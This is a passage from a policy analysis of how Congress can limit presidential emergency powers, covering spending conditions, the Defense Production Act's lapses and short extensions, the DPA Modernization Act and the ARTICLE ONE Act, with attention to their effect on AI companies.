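Congress can still restrict or end any of these powers through ordinary legislation, including conditions on spending. Mathias mentioned this option in 1985. Rosenberg and Rainey report that in December 2026 senators were discussing a Democratic proposal to use a year-end package to block money for offensive operations against Iran. A president may hesitate to veto a bill that also keeps the government open.

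Spending limits work best against actions that cost a lot, such as a war or a border wall. Ordering an AI lab to stop serving foreign customers costs the government very little. Congress could forbid officials to spend money enforcing the order, but the order would still be law, and the lab might fear prosecution once the spending limit ended.

### When a power expires instead

If Congress does nothing, the president can renew a national emergency every year, but most of the DPA has a sunset date and expires unless Congress extends it. To get the expired powers back, the president needs a majority in each chamber, and Congress can demand changes in return.

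Congress has usually renewed the DPA without much change. In 2018 it used the annual defense policy bill to extend the act for six years, from September 2019 to September 2025, but the extensions since then have been much shorter.

| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The DPA lapsed during a government shutdown, until November 12 |
| January 30, 2026 | Congress moved the date to September 30 |
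| September 30, 2026 | Congress moved the date to December 11 |
| December 11, 2026 | Congress had not settled an extension by December 3 |

The latest extension came in the stopgap funding bill that the House passed on September 1 (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). The bill replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the DPA's expiry provision (Congressional Record, 2026), which gave the act another 72 days and left its powers unchanged.

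Another short extension looks likely. Senator Mike Rounds expects a stopgap that lasts until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration has reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats prefer February. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the stopgap with the defense policy bill and other measures. Either bill could extend the DPA, but only through a specific provision, because funding the government does not automatically renew the act.

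If the DPA lapsed on December 11, the Commerce Department would lose its main authority to give an agency priority for cloud capacity. Some military orders could continue under the Selective Service Act. A company that had accepted a rated order on December 10 would probably still have to complete it, because the DPA preserves contracts and other obligations made before it expires. A company that received its first order on December 14 would have a strong argument for refusing, at least if the order was for a civilian purpose.

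Four sections do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service:

- Section 104 prevents the government from reading the DPA as authority for wage or price controls without Congress's approval.
- Section 707 protects companies from liability for complying with DPA orders.
- Section 708 allows competitors to make government-supervised agreements.
- Section 721 lets the government review foreign investments and lets the president block those that threaten national security.

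During a lapse, the president could still block a foreign company from buying a frontier lab, and labs could still seek approval for a joint safety agreement. But the government would lose its general power to require chip suppliers to fill its orders first.

Letting the act lapse is a crude way to control a president because it removes the power to speed up ventilator production or help defend the electric grid, along with the power to threaten an AI company. Members therefore have good reason to vote for an extension even when they dislike how a president has used the act.

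### New triggers for the DPA

The Congressional Research Service reports that the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would move the DPA's expiry date to September 30, 2031. It would also narrow the president's priority power under Title I, allowing orders only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act or a public health emergency.

The words "to address" could be an important limit. If they require a connection between the order and the emergency, a president could not use an emergency over sanctions on Libya to demand computing time for an unrelated project. But a president could probably use the 2015 cyber emergency to get accelerators for defending hospitals against foreign hackers.

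A dispute over contract terms, like the one between the Defense Department and Anthropic in February 2026, would be much harder to fit into an existing emergency. The president would have to declare a new emergency or argue that an old one covered the company's refusal. A new declaration would be public and would let Congress vote on ending it. Under current law, a president could order a lab to supply a model without giving Congress a fast-track vote.

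The new triggers could also disrupt ordinary defense purchases. If each of the Defense Department's many routine rated orders had to address a declared emergency, officials might have to rely more on the Selective Service Act or tie orders for missile parts to whatever emergency was in effect. If they got used to citing loosely related emergencies, they could do the same for AI, which would weaken the limit.

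Congress could avoid this by exempting military purchases of a company's ordinary products and requiring a declared emergency when an agency overrides a refusal or demands a new product. This would focus the limit on the disputed uses of the DPA. H.R. 7688 applies its triggers more broadly.

The five-year extension would make it easier for agencies and suppliers to plan, which is difficult when the act expires every few months. But Congress would lose its regular chance to demand changes while AI is changing quickly. The bill would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, with AI and semiconductors among its subjects. The subcommittee could warn Congress that the law was out of date but could not require Congress to update it.

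The House Financial Services Committee's 41–0 vote shows support from both parties, but the bill had no Senate companion in August. If Congress doesn't pass it before January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Making emergencies lapse without approval

Several bills would make national emergencies expire unless Congress approved them. The best known is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019. Under that bill, an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, and each yearly renewal would need another vote. Senator Rand Paul's REPUBLIC Act takes a similar approach. Committees in both chambers approved bills of this kind in 2024, with support from both parties, but Congress has not enacted one.

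This method is consistent with *Chadha* because Congress would be passing a law to continue an emergency. A president who now needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto would instead need a majority in both chambers. Trump declared the border emergency on February 15, 2019, so under the 30-day rule it would have ended on March 17 unless Congress approved it. By then the House had voted 245–182 and the Senate 59–41 to end it, so approval would have been very unlikely.

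If the law had required Congress to approve the 2025 energy emergency, Congress might well have done so. The Senate voted 52–47 to keep the emergency, and Republicans controlled the House. A president whose party controls Congress could often get approval under such a requirement, though members would have to put their support on record.

Supporters of these bills, including Goitein, argue that a president needs emergency powers most in the first days of a crisis, before Congress can respond, and that after a month Congress has had time to decide. The main counterargument is that some dangers last longer than 30 days, and a divided Congress might let necessary powers lapse because of an unrelated dispute. The DPA's lapse in 2025, during a shutdown over other matters, lends some support to that concern. A fast-track vote on approval would reduce the risk but could not guarantee that members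 would agree.

Sanctions complicate reform because almost all current emergencies rely on IEEPA, and a yearly vote on each could make sanctions less predictable for foreign governments and banks. The ARTICLE ONE Act therefore exempts emergencies that use only IEEPA. The exemption makes the bill easier to pass but much less useful to an AI company, because IEEPA is the emergency law a president would most likely use to stop a lab from serving foreign customers.

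Congress could let IEEPA sanctions on foreign governments continue under the present rules, but require approval after 30 days for an IEEPA order aimed at a named American company. The Trade Review Act, a bill Senators Maria Cantwell and Chuck Grassley introduced in April 2025, would similarly single out new tariffs, ending them after 60 days unless Congress approved them.

A 30-day limit would have come too late for Anthropic's customers in June 2026, even if it had covered export controls. It would matter more for slower actions, such as building a data center with emergency construction money, because contractors might not start work until Congress had voted. The ARTICLE ONE Act would also stop a president from declaring another emergency over the same circumstances after Congress had refused to approve the first.
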